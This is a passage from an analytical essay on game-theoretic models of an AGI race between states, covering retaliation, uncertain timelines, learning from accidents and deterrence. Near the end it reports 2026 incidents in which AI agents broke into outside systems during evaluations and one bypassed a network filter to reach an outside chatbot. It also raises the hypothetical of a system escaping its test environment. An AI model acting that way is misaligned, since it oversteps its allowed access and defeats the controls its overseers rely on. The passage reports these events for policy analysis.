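In the second version of the repeated game, countries can respond to what they have seen. Abraham and colleagues analyse the grim trigger plan, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The threat is believable because accelerating is the best response to a rival that will keep accelerating, unless the interim benefits of caution are very large.

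The RAND discussion emphasises interim payoffs here too, but its formula doesn't need them. Suppose they are zero and c is 10. A country that breaks restraint gets 66 if AGI arrives that same year. If AGI doesn't arrive, the rival retaliates, and the country can expect only 50. Keeping to restraint is worth 60, so breaking it is worthwhile only if

66h + 50(1 − h) > 60,

which requires h to be above 62.5 per cent. In general, restraint is stable if c is greater than h × g, whereas the static model required c to be greater than g. So the threat of retaliation can make restraint stable even in what was a prisoner's dilemma, unless AGI is likely to arrive before the rival can respond. The rival also has to notice that restraint has been broken, which is a separate problem.

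Uncertainty about the date helps keep this threat effective. If two players in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Cooperation could fail in a similar way in an AGI race. Suppose both countries know that h will rise above 62.5 per cent in 2030 and stay there. Both will race in 2030 whatever happened earlier, so the threat of retaliation can't deter racing in 2029, and both race then too. If caution has no interim advantage, the same reasoning applies to every earlier year back to the present. It doesn't apply if the countries only have a vague expectation that AGI will come "some time in the next few decades".

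### A technology that is either close or distant

The countries in the repeated game don't know when AGI will arrive, but they know h, they agree on it, and it never changes. So after ten years without AGI, they have learned nothing about whether it will arrive in the eleventh. Real governments are unsure of h itself, because they don't know whether present methods are nearly enough or whether several discoveries are still missing.

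The following calculation adds that kind of doubt to the RAND model. Suppose h is either 5 or 35 per cent, and both states think the two values are equally likely. As before, g − c is 6 and m is 1, and for now neither state threatens to retaliate.

If each state has to commit to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable. The expected wait is 19 years at the low arrival rate and 1.9 years at the high rate, which averages to about 10.4 years, well above the threshold of 6. A model that used only the average arrival rate, 20 per cent, would wrongly predict a race, because the expected wait at that rate is only four years.

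States behave differently if they can choose again each year. A state that accelerates for one year gains 6 if AGI arrives that year and loses 1 if it doesn't. Only the average chance of arrival that year matters, and accelerating is worthwhile if that chance is above 1/7. Each year without AGI makes the low arrival rate more likely, so the average chance falls.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives this year, if it hasn't already | Choice |
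|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Race |
| 2 | 17% | Race |
| 3 | 14.6% | Race |
| 4 | 12.3% | Hold back |

The states race for three years and then hold back. There is a 43 per cent chance that AGI arrives during those three years, so restraint may well come too late.

A state that commits to a pace must keep it whether AGI is close or distant. Restraint lowers its payoff by about 4 if AGI is close and raises it by 13 if AGI is distant, so it accepts the smaller loss for the larger gain. A state that can revise its choice can avoid this trade-off by racing while AGI might be close, then collecting most of the benefits of caution later if AGI turns out to be distant. But its rival can do the same, and both end up worse off. If a year of mutual racing gives each state a payoff 1 lower than a year of mutual restraint, the freedom to revise lowers each state's payoff by about 6.4. Both would do better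 to sign a long agreement than one that came up for renewal every year.

The threat of retaliation would remove the difference. Both possible arrival rates are below 62.5 per cent, so two states that watched each other and would respond to a breach could hold back from the first year onward, whichever rate was correct. The states that race for three years do so because they treat each year's choice as if it had no effect on the next.

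Whether AGI comes to seem closer or further away also matters. In this example, there is no visible progress before AGI arrives, so it seems further away as time passes. If research does produce visible progress, AGI may seem closer instead. Suppose both states see h rise from 5 per cent by 2.5 points a year. Without the threat of retaliation, they can hold back for four years and then start racing in the fifth, when h reaches 15 per cent.

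### Why would a state wait at all?

The discussion so far has been about how fast states choose to go. Late in a race, a state may have to decide when to deploy a system that is ready. Economists have studied similar decisions in business, where uncertainty is normally a reason to wait.

Suppose an investment costs 100 and cannot be undone. Next year it will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal odds. Investing today has an expected profit of 20. A firm that waits can invest only if the value is 180, for an expected profit of 40. If the possible values were 220 and 20, the average would be the same, but the expected profit from waiting would be 60 because the firm avoids a bigger mistake. Economists call the opportunity to invest later a real option.

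A rival can destroy the option's value by taking the prize first. In the original example, the firm should invest today if the chance that a rival will do so within the year is above 50 per cent. With the wider range of values, that threshold rises to 67 per cent. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) studies two firms competing for a patent of unpredictable value through research that may fail. Either one firm invests early and the other follows later, or both hold off for a long time. Greater uncertainty about the patent's value favours the long delay, while a greater fear of losing favours early investment by one firm.

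Preemption has another meaning in research on patent races, where a leader preempts its rivals by making them give up. In one group of models, which includes Lippman and McCardle's *Preemption in R&D races* (1988), research proceeds in predictable steps and the slightest lead makes rivals give up, because a firm that is certain to come second saves money by stopping. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that this result depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. If it can, the race continues.

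No country gives up in the RAND model because accelerating has no downside for either one except the danger that both share. A private cost would change that. In the earlier example, where one state would come first 95 per cent of the time, the laggard gained only 4.8 by accelerating while the leader held back. If the faster programme cost the laggard 5, it would stay at the slower pace. Uncertainty about the technology can therefore prolong a race by giving the laggard hope of a breakthrough, while uncertainty about the value of success can delay a race.

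### Why the size of the disaster drops out of Tan's model

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, applies this way of thinking to AGI. Two players can each deploy at any moment. AGI has a value V, which changes unpredictably over time, and deploying it costs I. With probability π it works safely, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. The more time the players have had for safety research, the higher π is. In the winner-takes-all case, the player that deploys expects

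πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The shared loss cancels out, as noted earlier, so a player prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose I is 10 and π is 80 per cent. The table applies Tan's formulas to three sizes of disaster.

| Cost of disaster to each player (D) | V above which a player would rather go first than second | V above which deploying beats a payoff of zero | V above which deploying benefits the two players together |
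|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the second and third columns the "suicide region". In this region, a player deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. For example, if V is 30 and D is 100, deploying is worth −6 and being second is worth −20. The gap widens as the disaster gets worse.

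Tan gets this result by comparing going first with going second at the same moment, which leaves out the possibility that waiting makes the technology safer. But a player that waits might find that its rival has waited too, giving both another year for safety research.

To add that possibility to the example, suppose π would rise to 90 per cent after a year and V would stay at 30. Suppose also that two players deploying at the same time would each have an even chance of being first, and only the first would pay I. If both wait a year, each expects 8.5 − 0.1D. A player that deploys today while the other waits expects 14 − 0.2D, so waiting together is stable if D is above 55. Deploying together today is also stable, which makes this a coordination game. The worse the disaster, the more risk of a rival deploying today a player should accept before it stops waiting. If D is 100, it should wait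 unless it thinks that risk is above 39 per cent. If D is 1,000, the limit rises to 93 per cent.

Tan argues that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his model describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes its rival will accelerate. On that reading the two models agree, because the shared harm also drops out of the RAND comparison once the rival is racing. But the claim that no disaster is large enough to deter deployment then applies only to players who no longer expect each other to hold back.

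The result also requires both players to be equally safe. If a player thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, the disaster no longer cancels out. At D = 100, the value above which it would rather go first falls from 12.5 to zero, so greater fear of disaster makes it deploy sooner. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. If it instead thinks its rival's system is 90 per cent likely to be safe, the same formula gives a threshold of 25, and greater fear makes it more willing to let the rival go first.

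The other requirement is that the player that goes second suffers the disaster in full. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff in which holding fire preserves the peace. In that standoff, only attacking risks disaster, so a worse disaster makes a first strike less attractive.

Although the model is set in continuous time, the unpredictable path of V doesn't affect these results. The thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, so they don't depend on V's growth rate or volatility. Tan acknowledges this and leaves the value of waiting to later research. His paper therefore doesn't show that the fear of being second outweighs the value of waiting for AGI. Both players in his model can see V, whereas in Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), *Preemption Games with Private Information*, competitors have private information that changes over time, which is closer to a contest between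 secret national programmes.

Tan's remedies would change the payoffs. If the player that deploys had to pay an extra penalty of 2D after a failure, it would deploy only when doing so benefited both players, but Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money in advance. The alternative is to share the prize, which, like raising B in the RAND model, gives players less reason to fear coming second. In the example with D = 100, the player that came second would need 40 per cent of the value, and with D = 1,000 it would need 49 per cent.

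### How far apart are the forecasts?

Forecasts published in 2026 imply very different arrival rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), gives the AI Futures Project's view in November. The group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

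| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agree that an AI system on sale beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
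| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Every occupation can be automated | 50% chance by 2098 |

Some of the spread comes from the definitions. The AI Impacts survey put the milestones in the last two rows 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that its authors don't fully understand why. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires a product on the market and a panel that agrees about it, so it could come well after a laboratory had built a militarily important system. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they are poor predictions of what would happen if states held back.

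Different definitions are unlikely to explain all of the gap between the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that their milestone will be reached this century and, if it is, a 25 per cent chance that this will happen by 2039. Together, these imply an arrival rate of just under 2 per cent a year. The AI Futures Project's range for AI that surpasses top experts implies roughly 30 to 60 per cent a year. In the running example with c = 10 and no retaliation, the lower rate makes holding back the best choice whatever the rival does, while the higher rates make racing the best choice. With retaliation, restraint is stable in both cases, although the top of the AI Futures Project's range is close to the 62.5 per cent limit.

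These dates can change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update followed a report in which METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. The AI Futures Project attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of its model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before this news, so its forecasts might have changed since.

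Other observers read the evidence differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real-world tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. That is a reason to treat the later dates with some caution, though accuracy over 18 months doesn't guarantee accuracy over a decade. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews the forecasts of five groups and judges none of them especially reliable.

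A short timeline may also change the danger. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on course to control a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, and they call for a pause. In the running example, this would mean that c is higher when h is higher. If an early arrival raised c from 10 to 25, mutual restraint would be stable at any arrival rate, as long as caution had no downside before the technology arrived. In the RAND model, the danger does not depend on the date, so the model shows only how a short timeline encourages racing.

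### Two states with different dates

Two governments could each adopt one of these forecasts. Suppose both put c at 10 and m at 1, neither threatens to retaliate, and State 1 puts h at 35 per cent. State 1 races whatever State 2 does. If State 2 puts h at 10 per cent, it races too, though it would have preferred mutual restraint. If it puts h at 2 per cent, it holds back even though State 1 races, because it expects almost 50 years of benefit from caution.

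Disagreement about when the technology will arrive has a different effect from disagreement about danger in the static RAND model, where the more worried state always followed the less worried one. A state that expects the technology to arrive late can gain from holding back alone. But if it is wrong about the date, it would be in serious trouble, because its rival would have a 70 per cent chance of getting the technology first and might do so soon.

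Time can settle this kind of disagreement without negotiation. Suppose again that the arrival rate is either 5 or 35 per cent a year, and that State 1 thinks the high rate is 90 per cent likely while State 2 thinks it is only 10 per cent likely. If they choose anew each year, both race at first, State 2 only because State 1 does. After four years without AGI, State 2 is confident enough of a long wait to hold back even if State 1 keeps racing. State 1 also holds back after eight years without AGI, an outcome to which it would initially have given less than a 10 per cent chance and State 2 a 60 per cent chance. The states would learn little about c from those eight years, and what they could learn about the danger in other ways is a separate question.

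### What players do in simulated races

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments and AI companies competing to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports the recollections of three facilitators who ran 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between 2020 and 2024.

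The facilitators recalled that several teams often reached the technology at the same time. That contradicts the RAND assumption that exactly one country develops AGI, and it casts doubt on Tan's assumption that the second player gets almost nothing. If near-ties are common, A − B may be smaller than governments fear, which would reduce the racing gain. But near-ties didn't make the games peaceful. Races tended to split the teams into national blocs, and the losing side often used military action to stop the other from deploying the technology. Players found cooperation hard and often deceived each other, even after agreeing to slow down.

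This is weak evidence about how states would respond to an uncertain date. The facilitators described patterns from memory rather than measuring how often they occurred, and the designers had built the exercise around a race. The players also knew the game was about transformative AI, so they had little reason to plan for a world in which it took 50 years or never came. A better test would give different groups different odds of arrival and compare how soon each group started to race.

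## What changes when states learn about the danger as they go?

In most of the examples so far, the states' estimates of the shared cost c stayed fixed. Real governments will see test results, accidents and long stretches without accidents, and their estimates will change. How much this matters depends on what they don't know at the start, because some kinds of doubt about the danger don't disrupt cooperation even if nobody resolves them.

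### An unknown danger point

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten, and each group had to buy enough chips to avoid a disaster. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few, every member lost about €15 more. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

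| Chips needed | Loss if the group fell short | Average number bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the number of chips needed was ruinous, because it made each chip matter less to the student buying it. When everyone knows that the group needs exactly 150, a student who buys one expensive chip too few saves 95 cents (the price less the 5 cents it would have paid back) and loses €15. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes this case as one in which nature herself enforces the agreement. When the number could be anything from 100 to 200, the same student still saves 95 cents but raises the risk of disaster by only one percentage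 point, which costs that student 15 cents on average. The chip is worth €2 to the group, twice its price, so all ten would be better off if everyone kept buying. The known threshold had made the game a coordination game, and uncertainty about it turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

By the same arithmetic, cooperation can survive only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, because an expensive chip is worth buying only if €15 divided by the width of the range is more than 95 cents. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 more students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups in ten made themselves completely safe and the other six kept at least a 30 per cent chance of escape. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed. Students also kept their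 pledges less often when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 55 per cent at 140–160 and 18 per cent at 100–200.

A race can have the same structure. Suppose that each state can accelerate in ten small steps, each worth a tenth of the racing gain, or 1.6, and that each state would lose 80 in a disaster. If both know where the danger point is, neither wants to take the step that crosses it. If the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 100 steps, each step adds one percentage point of risk, an expected loss of only 0.8 for each state, so both take all ten steps. Their gains cancel out, and each faces a 20 per cent chance of losing 80.

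The collapse in the experiment is less certain to happen between two states. The students stood to lose €15, not much more than the €11 they could spend on preventing the loss. If they had stood to lose €150, cooperation could have survived a range about 158 chips wide, enough to include the worst case that Barrett and Dannenberg tested. A government that fears extinction may therefore hold back even when it is very unsure where the danger begins. In other respects, the experiment made cooperation easier than it would be between states. No student won a prize when another fell behind, everyone knew the exact range, and all of them faced the same costs.

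### When a warning arrives halfway

The students in those experiments received no new information before they had to choose. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) added a warning. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player could contribute up to $4 a round from a fund of $40. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and in the sixth round some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

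| Information about the threshold | Average total | Groups reaching $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

Only the precise warning clearly raised contributions. Even the rise from 30 to 70 per cent in the last column could be due to chance, because each condition had only ten groups.

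A warning may also show that avoiding the danger will take more effort than expected. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a further experiment with 750 people in groups of five. Halfway through, some groups were told that the threshold was around 150 tokens, rather than around 100 as they had been led to expect. They then contributed much more, but only 28 per cent of those given a rough warning and 36 per cent of those given a precise one reached 150. Among groups that had faced the higher threshold from the start, 28 per cent reached 150 when the threshold was uncertain and 64 per cent when they knew the exact figure. The groups that received a warning had spent five rounds working towards a target that was too low. Two states that discover the danger late may be in a similar position, particularly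 if they have already built the dangerous systems.

### Learning from accidents

In those experiments the warning came from outside, but states in a race would learn mostly from the technology itself. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, describes this learning.

Suppose both states think there is a 30 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, acceleration will cost each of them 80, and if it isn't, acceleration will cost nothing. The shared cost c is therefore 0.3 × 80 = 24. Suppose also that a dangerous technology causes a visible but minor accident in 20 per cent of periods, even at the ordinary pace of development, and that a safe one never does. After one period without an accident, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to

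(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 25.5 per cent,

and it falls further with each quiet period. The racing gain is still 16, and neither state threatens to retaliate.

| What the states have seen | Chance of danger | Shared cost (c) | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 24 | 67% |
| One quiet period | 26% | 20.4 | 78% |
| Two quiet periods | 22% | 17.2 | 93% |
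| Three quiet periods | 18% | 14.4 | No amount is enough |
| An accident at any time | 100% | 80 | 20% |

After three quiet periods, c has dropped below 16 and the coordination game has become a prisoner's dilemma. The technology and the rivalry have not changed, and the states have reasoned correctly from what they saw. Restraint may fail even sooner, because it requires more trust after each quiet period. Two states that are each 75 per cent sure the other will hold back would show restraint at first, then start racing after a single quiet period.

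One accident reverses all this. Because a safe technology never has accidents in this example, the states become certain of the danger, and each can hold back even if it thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to race. In practice, safe systems sometimes fail too. If they had accidents in 5 per cent of periods, it would take four quiet periods to push c below 16, and an accident after that would raise c to about 37. This is still enough to restore the coordination game, but two states that see the same accident could now disagree about whether it showed that the technology is dangerous or was just the result of bad engineering.

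### Why a long quiet record may prove little

The calculation assumes that a dangerous technology would already be showing its faults. But some of the faults that worry AI researchers would appear only at high capability. A system that would break out of its test environment if it could will stay inside while it lacks the ability. For such faults, years of good behaviour from weak systems are poor evidence about strong ones.

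Suppose that, if the technology is dangerous, there is only a one-in-four chance that today's systems are capable enough to show it. Three quiet periods then reduce the chance of danger from 30 per cent to 27 per cent, and c to 21.9. However long the quiet continues, c never falls below about 19.5, because even if the technology is dangerous, today's systems probably can't show it. A state that reasons this way doesn't slide into a prisoner's dilemma.

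Its rival might instead believe that faults would be visible by now. The rival would then put c at 14.4 after three quiet periods and accelerate, and in the RAND model the more cautious state follows. Both states started at 30 per cent and saw the same events, but they interpreted them differently. Evidence can therefore create disagreement about the danger as well as resolve it.

Early accidents that do limited harm are valuable for the same reason. They are most useful if they happen while the systems are still too weak to cause a disaster. A disaster would also remove all doubt about the danger, but too late for anyone to act on it.

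### Is more evidence always better?

Evidence that takes no time or resources to gather can't hurt a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. Like the firm that waits before investing, a society with no rivals does better to watch first unless waiting means giving up a lot. If it would gain 30 from the same technology, adopting it at once is worth 30 − 24 = 6 on average, while waiting for three quiet periods of small trials before adopting it is worth 13.3.

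Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study this choice for a whole economy that learns over time how badly people might misuse a technology such as generative AI. They find that the best path is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the damage would be proportional to the gain in productivity, a technology that improves more quickly should spread more slowly. The abstract of the published version adds that the damage must also be large. The reason is that a technology with more potential would also do more damage if it turned out badly, while the economy can still adopt it later, once the risks are better understood.

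Firms left to themselves don't follow this path, because they don't bear all of the harm they cause. But caution also has drawbacks. Gans (2024), who also studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

With two states in a race, evidence can make both worse off even if it is free and accurate. Suppose they trust each other enough to hold back at c = 24, so each expects 60. Now suppose they see three periods of evidence before they choose. There is an 85 per cent chance of no accident in those periods, in which case both race and each expects 45.6. If there is an accident, both hold back and each expects 60. The average is 47.7, so learning leaves each state 12.3 worse off. Neither can avoid this by ignoring the evidence,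 since its rival has seen it too and will act on it.

The result reverses if the states don't trust each other. If each puts the chance of the other holding back at 50 per cent, both race at c = 24 and expect 36. Seeing the evidence first raises this to 47.7, because an accident would frighten them into holding back. A study of the danger is therefore most useful to rivals who are about to race. If rivals are already holding back, a reassuring result threatens that restraint, so they might do well to agree in advance how much reassurance would justify going faster.

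### Letting the other side go first

Somebody has to try a technology to produce evidence about it, and each state would rather that the other did. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses this problem with players who see each other's results and divide their effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that is either good or worthless for everybody. Only a good option produces successes, which come at random intervals, so the first success proves that the option is good. The longer the players try it without success, the more pessimistic they all become. Health authorities testing a new drug are in this situation if they share their data, as are oil companies exploring the same new area.

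Each player bears the burden of its own experiments, but all of them learn from the results, so they experiment too little. Suppose a good risky option returns twice as much as the safe one, and successes arrive at the same rate at which players discount the future. A player who ignored the value of information would give up on the risky option when the chance of its being good fell below 50 per cent. A lone player who took that value into account would continue down to 33 per cent. Two players who cooperated would continue down to 25 per cent, because each result would inform them both. Keller and colleagues show that when the two act separately and follow the same strategy, they give up at 33 per cent, as if each were alone. They also learn more slowly than if they cooperated, because each holds back some effort in the hope that the other will experiment instead. Taking turns helps, and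 the more equally the players share the burden, the better they do.

In the model, other players' actions matter only through what they reveal, so nobody loses anything when another player succeeds. A race adds a penalty for going second, which can easily outweigh the benefit of watching someone else go first. The model therefore doesn't show that rival states will wait for each other to test advanced AI.

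Suppose a state could deploy an AI system to run its power grid. There is a 70 per cent chance that the system works and brings a gain of 40, and a 30 per cent chance that it fails and brings a loss of 80 to the state that deployed it. The expected value of going first is 28 − 24 = 4. A state that goes second can see whether the system worked and deploy only if it did, so it expects 28. But if the first to deploy also gains an advantage of 16 and the other loses 16, going first is worth 20 and going second only 12. The state prefers to go first whenever that advantage is above 12. If a failure would harm both countries, going second doesn't avoid the damage, so there is less reason to wait.

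Free-riding is therefore more likely when a use of AI is risky mainly to the user and brings little strategic advantage. In a race for a decisive military technology, states are likely to experiment too much.

Other work on experimentation identifies reasons for players to keep going. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) discusses the encouragement effect, first described by Bolton and Harris, in which a pioneer continues past the point where it would stop if it were alone. It continues because good results may bring the others back to the risky option, and it can then learn from their experiments. This can't happen in the model of Keller and colleagues, because everyone learns all there is to know from one success.

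Dong finds another form of encouragement when one player has private information. If that player keeps up its effort, the other infers that the first has seen something promising and works harder too. In an AI race, a government could read a rival's continued speed as evidence that the rival's secret tests had gone well. That inference is reasonable between research partners, but a rival may also keep going because it is afraid of losing. A state that mistakes this fear for confidence in the test results will underestimate the danger, and its own acceleration may then reassure the rival.

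### A race in which knowledge grows

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, the preliminary 2022 paper by Stafford and colleagues, models a race between two states that includes a form of learning. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, which both can see. In every period each state has some chance of moving up a level, so the laggard can catch up with the leader or overtake it. The states decide whether to deploy the technology now or wait. A state at level 2, for instance, can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

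The more powerful version is more likely to win the race. If both states deploy, the state with the more powerful version gets the first chance to succeed or to cause a disaster. A failed attempt that does no damage leaves the race open. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity and lies between 0 and 1. A disaster gives both −1, so it is always worse than losing. A state may still deploy early, partly to win and partly to stop its rival from trying something reckless.

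One of the paper's main results is that safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In an example with fairly low enmity (0.3) and one state a level ahead, the outcome depends on the chance that the most powerful version available causes a disaster when used. If that chance is above about 20 per cent, neither state deploys while the gap lasts, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the leader uses the weaker version and the laggard still waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level. Below 17 per cent, each uses its most powerful version from the start. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent therefore increases the overall chance of disaster, because both states then use their most powerful versions from the start instead of holding back.

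In the running example, safety research that reduced c from 25 to 10 would have the same effect, because it would replace stable restraint, worth 60 to each state, with a race worth 50. Each state's payoff would rise back towards 60 only as further research brought c down towards zero. But when states are already racing, any reduction in c benefits them. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that safety research is more reliably helpful between bitter enemies, who would deploy dangerous systems anyway. They suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a modest safety improvement until they have a large one.

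Whether a laggard waits until it has caught up depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying the simplest version ends the race, in victory or disaster. If this product is very small, neither state needs to deploy anything before mastering the technology, and there is no risk. At middling values the laggard waits, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. At high values it deploys without waiting, and a gap is more dangerous because a state that has caught up can get the same performance more safely. These results hold under certain conditions on the risks and the pace of progress, and similar patterns appear with a third state, with damage confined to the state that caused it, or without the perfectly safe level.

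But the states in this model do not learn how dangerous the technology is, because they know the risk of every version from the beginning. Their growing knowledge makes the technology safer to use, and a disaster, the one event they could have learned about the risk from, ends the game. A government in a real race would be learning both how to control a known danger, as in the model, and whether the danger exists, as in the accident example. It could easily confuse the two, because a year without accidents might mean that its engineers had become better at preventing them or that there had been little to prevent.

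### What developers did after the incidents of 2026

Accidents can change how AI companies behave in the middle of a race, as events in the summer and autumn of 2026 show. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

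In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

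This is roughly what the accident example predicts, since companies that had been moving fast saw something go wrong and slowed down. It is harder to tell whether they had come to see AI in general as more dangerous or only saw more risk to themselves. A company whose agents have attacked someone else's computers has reason to stop either way, because it faces investigations, lawsuits and the chance of a repeat. The pauses also came mainly from the companies whose own systems had failed. If the accidents had revealed a danger common to all such systems, every developer should have become more worried.

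There are some signs of that wider effect. In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. But the race didn't stop. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September, days after OpenAI's broader pause.

Governments, the players in the RAND model, changed course less than the companies did. The United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, and six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither step required anyone to slow down. On the day of the accord, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle'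 AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). Washington may have thought that the incidents revealed little new danger, or it may have become more worried and still expected China to race, and its conduct would look the same in either case.

The incident channel could still affect what both governments learn. In the accident example, three quiet periods were enough to start a race because the states would have seen every accident. If half of all accidents stayed secret and both states knew it, it would take six quiet periods.

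## Does uncertainty strengthen or weaken deterrence by threat of attack?

A state that thinks its rival's AI programme is becoming dangerous can race, hold back or attack the programme. A preventive attack is sabotage or military action meant to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later. Some writers think the threat of one could keep every state from rushing to build superintelligence. Uncertainty makes such an attack less attractive, but it can also make the threat less frightening.

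### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the proposal against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say that capable nations would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed an imminent threat to their survival. These nations might secretly spoil a training run or launch an open cyberattack, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. If both sides expected this, neither would gain by rushing ahead.

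The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a state that attacks can expect a devastating reply. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Under MAIM, a state would have to respond to research and construction that have not yet hurt anyone.

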